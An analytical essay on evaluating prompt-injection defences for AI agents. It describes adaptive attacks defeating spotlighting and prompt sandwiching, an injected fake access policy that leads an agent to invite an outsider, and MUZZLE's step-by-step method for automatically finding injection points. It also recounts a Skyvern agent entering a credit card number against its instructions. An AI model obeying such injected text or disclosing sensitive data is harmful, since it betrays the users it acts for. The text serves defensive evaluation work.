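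Two of these defences work by changing the text given to the model. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts and tells the model to pay special attention to them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated office, had success rates as low as 1%. The researchers then used a program that proposed many attack wordings, scored the results, and had a language model rewrite the best ones for the next round. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

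One successful piece of injected text claimed that an access policy required the agent to complete some steps before continuing with the user's request. The first step was to invite an outsider to the company's messaging service. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop a task-aligned injection like this one.

The researchers also ran a public attack competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. So people can beat both defences in many ways, but these counts don't show how many attempts an ordinary attacker would need.

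Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a great deal of computing time and, in some tests, full access to the model's internals. Someone who writes one hostile kettle review and never learns what happened to it has neither, so the success rates above 90% don't predict what share of hostile reviews will work. They do show that a determined attacker can probably defeat the defence, which matters because anyone can install a popular agent and practise on it in private.

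Syros, Rose and colleagues, in *MUZZLE*, automated that kind of practice for web agents. Their system works on linked copies of a software repository, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool:

1. It runs the agent on an ordinary task and records what the agent reads and clicks.
2. It ranks the places along that route where an attacker could write, such as a reply to a forum post.
3. It puts a placeholder in the best place and runs the agent again to see how the text reaches the model.
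4. It writes an instruction to fit that context and tests variations on the model alone.
5. It places the most promising version on the site and runs the whole agent.
6. If the agent ignored the text, the system rewrites it. If the agent never saw the text, the system tries another place.

The paper reports 44 "distinct" attacks, but its tables show that 44 is the number of successful searches, with repeated searches for the same goal counted separately. There were 100 searches, five for each combination of goal, model and harness. The agent took up the attacker's goal in 71 searches and completed it in 44. One representative search took about 15 minutes.

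Counting partial success can also reverse a comparison between two agents. In 15 searches on the forum, a GPT-4o agent took up the attacker's goal 12 times but completed it only 7 times, because it often returned to the user's task midway. A GPT-4.1 agent took it up 10 times and completed it all 10 times. GPT-4o therefore looks worse than GPT-4.1 only if incomplete attacks count.

Syros and colleagues compared their adaptive attacks with the fixed texts from the WASP tests, in 30 runs each. The adaptive attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time and the fixed texts 20%. This gap overstates the advantage of adapting, because the researchers chose goals for which their system had already found a working attack. None of the agents in these tests had a dedicated defence against injection, so the figures are also a poor guide to products that have one.

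An adaptive test is much better at exposing a weak defence than at proving a strong one. A successful attack shows that the defence has a gap, but if every attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker may have lacked skill, time or luck. A developer who reports a low attack success rate should therefore also report how hard the attackers tried.

### Comparing developers' figures

Outsiders can compare products fairly by giving them the same tasks and scoring them the same way. *Harness Matters* did this with two commercial agents and found similar overall attack success rates, 17% for Claude Computer Use and 15% for Gemini Computer Use. The differences were larger for specific types of attack. Claude carried out 10% of malicious users' requests, compared with 1% for Gemini, but deceptive designs succeeded slightly more often against Gemini, at 26% compared with 22%. The agents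 used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the results may not apply to either company's other models.

Rates published by developers are harder to compare. Anthropic's injection rate for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra would be comparable only if both companies had used the same attacks, tasks, number of attempts and definition of success. Both would also have to specify the harness and active safeguards. If each company had used its own attackers, the lower rate might be due to weaker attackers.

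### From 300 trials to 50,000 pages a day

Suppose a test meets all these conditions and none of its 300 attacks succeeds. If the true success rate per attempt is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out only rates above about 1%. This limit is approximately 3/n.

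A rate of 1% can still be high for an attacker who keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%.

A large service makes many attempts possible every day. Suppose its agents read 50,000 pages a day, one page in 10,000 is hostile, and 2% of hostile pages succeed. The expected number of successes per day is

50,000 × (1/10,000) × 0.02 = 0.1,

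or one every ten days on average. To show with 95% confidence that the same service would average less than one success a year, its developer would need about 5,500 independent trials without a single success.

This arithmetic is useful for judging the scale of the problem, but several of its assumptions fail in practice. One is that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials consist of 30 attack texts used ten times each, and each text gives the same result every time, the developer effectively has 30 trials. The highest success rate compatible with no observed successes is then about 10%, not 1%.

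Attempts after deployment aren't independent either. Suppose the 1% average comes from one text in a hundred that always works, while the others never do. An attacker who posts a single random text on 100 pages has a 1% chance of any success, but if that text works, it works on all 100 pages. An attacker who tests 100 different texts in private has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it everywhere.

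Even a single agent's earlier attempts at a task can affect its later ones. In a case from *Harness Matters*, an agent using Skyvern 1.0 filled in a job application that asked for a credit card number. It recognised the request as unsafe and left the field empty, but it didn't notice that it had submitted the form successfully, so it started again. After several rounds, it decided that the number was necessary and entered it, although its instructions against giving out sensitive information hadn't changed.

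The success rate can also change once attackers learn about a defence. If the 2% in the example came from fixed attacks and adaptive ones raised it to 95%, the service would expect almost five successful attacks a day. That number could fall if the developer fixed the weakness after the first report, or if a website's moderators deleted the hostile text.

The figure of one page in 10,000 is the least certain. Google found injected text on the public web but gave no totals, and attackers don't place it at random. They can target popular posts or raise a page's search ranking so that more agents find it. A service might then go months without a successful attack and have hundreds in one afternoon. The average would hide this pattern, which matters to a company that has to compensate its customers or shut the service down in time.

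The calculation also counts every successful attack equally, whether it makes an agent open an advertisement or empty a bank account. To estimate losses, a company would have to repeat the calculation for each kind of harm, using its own agents' permissions.

### The weakest necessary evidence

An attack success rate is only one part of the case for deploying an agent. Singh and colleagues propose a rule for combining it with the other parts. They divide the evidence from a test into 15 kinds, such as how completely the test recorded what happened, how realistic its timing was and whether it included attacks. For each claim, an assessor grades each kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong.

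Let D be the claim, Rel(D) the kinds of evidence it can't do without, and e(d) the grade for evidence of kind d. The support for the claim can be no higher than

L(D) = min e(d), for d in Rel(D).

In other words, the weakest necessary kind of evidence sets the limit. One of the paper's examples is an agent that completes most of its tasks in WebArena, the set of copied websites, and in ToolSandbox, which simulates other software tools. Somebody then claims that it is safe to use with real accounts. The paper grades the evidence for that claim as follows:

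| Kind of evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Records of what happened | Strong | The test keeps the agent's complete run |
| Repeatability | Strong | The tasks have fixed versions |
| Attacks | Weak | The test leaves out indirect prompt injection |
| Transfer to real consequences | Weak | The test leaves out actions that nobody can undo |
| Containment | Absent | Nothing shows that permission checks would limit the agent on real accounts |

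The claim's overall grade is therefore "absent". This means that the test can't support the claim that the agent is safe, not that the agent is dangerous. Running ten times as many tasks wouldn't change the grade, and neither would adding a thorough injection test, unless somebody also tested the permission checks. The results do support the narrower claim that the agent can complete these tasks with these simulated tools.

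Grading a test by its weakest kind of evidence seems right for the claim itself, because an agent's skill at shopping can't compensate for a lack of evidence about its spending limit. But the rule gives the same grade to a test with one weak kind of evidence and a test with only weak evidence, even though the second needs much more work. Singh and colleagues therefore keep the separate grades alongside the minimum.

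The rule is too lenient when a claim depends on several safeguards working together. There may be strong evidence that each of three safeguards works 90% of the time, but if their failures are independent, all three work only 73% of the time. Combinations can also create new problems. An agent might resist injections on normal pages and recover from network errors when no injection is present, yet follow an injection on an error page. The paper acknowledges that strong grades for every kind of evidence don't prove that the whole system is safe, and that the rule gives no probability of safety.

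Subjectivity is a more serious problem. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades in their comparison themselves, using written criteria. They see no evidence about real accounts in a spending limit that worked on a copy of a shop, but another assessor might give it moderate credit. The overall grade in the example would then rise from "absent" to "weak". Because the overall grade is the lowest individual grade, a single disputed grade can decide the result. An assessor can also improve the result by deciding that an awkward kind of evidence isn't necessary. Singh and colleagues forbid this and require a reason for each choice, but someone still has to judge whether the reasons are good enough.

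Having two groups grade the same test separately would show how much the results depend on the assessor. Their disagreements would also show which evidence the developer needs to improve or explain. Until somebody does this, the list of missing evidence is more informative than the overall grade.

The rule also shows how a safeguard outside the model can make a claim easier to support. Suppose a company claims only that its agent can't spend more than £40 on a kettle. If separate software enforces the limit, the company doesn't have to show that the model resists every injection, only that the software receives the true total, can't be bypassed and stops the payment in time. But if the software relies on a price the agent read from the page, a false price could defeat both the agent and the limit, and the company would again need evidence about how the agent handles hostile pages.
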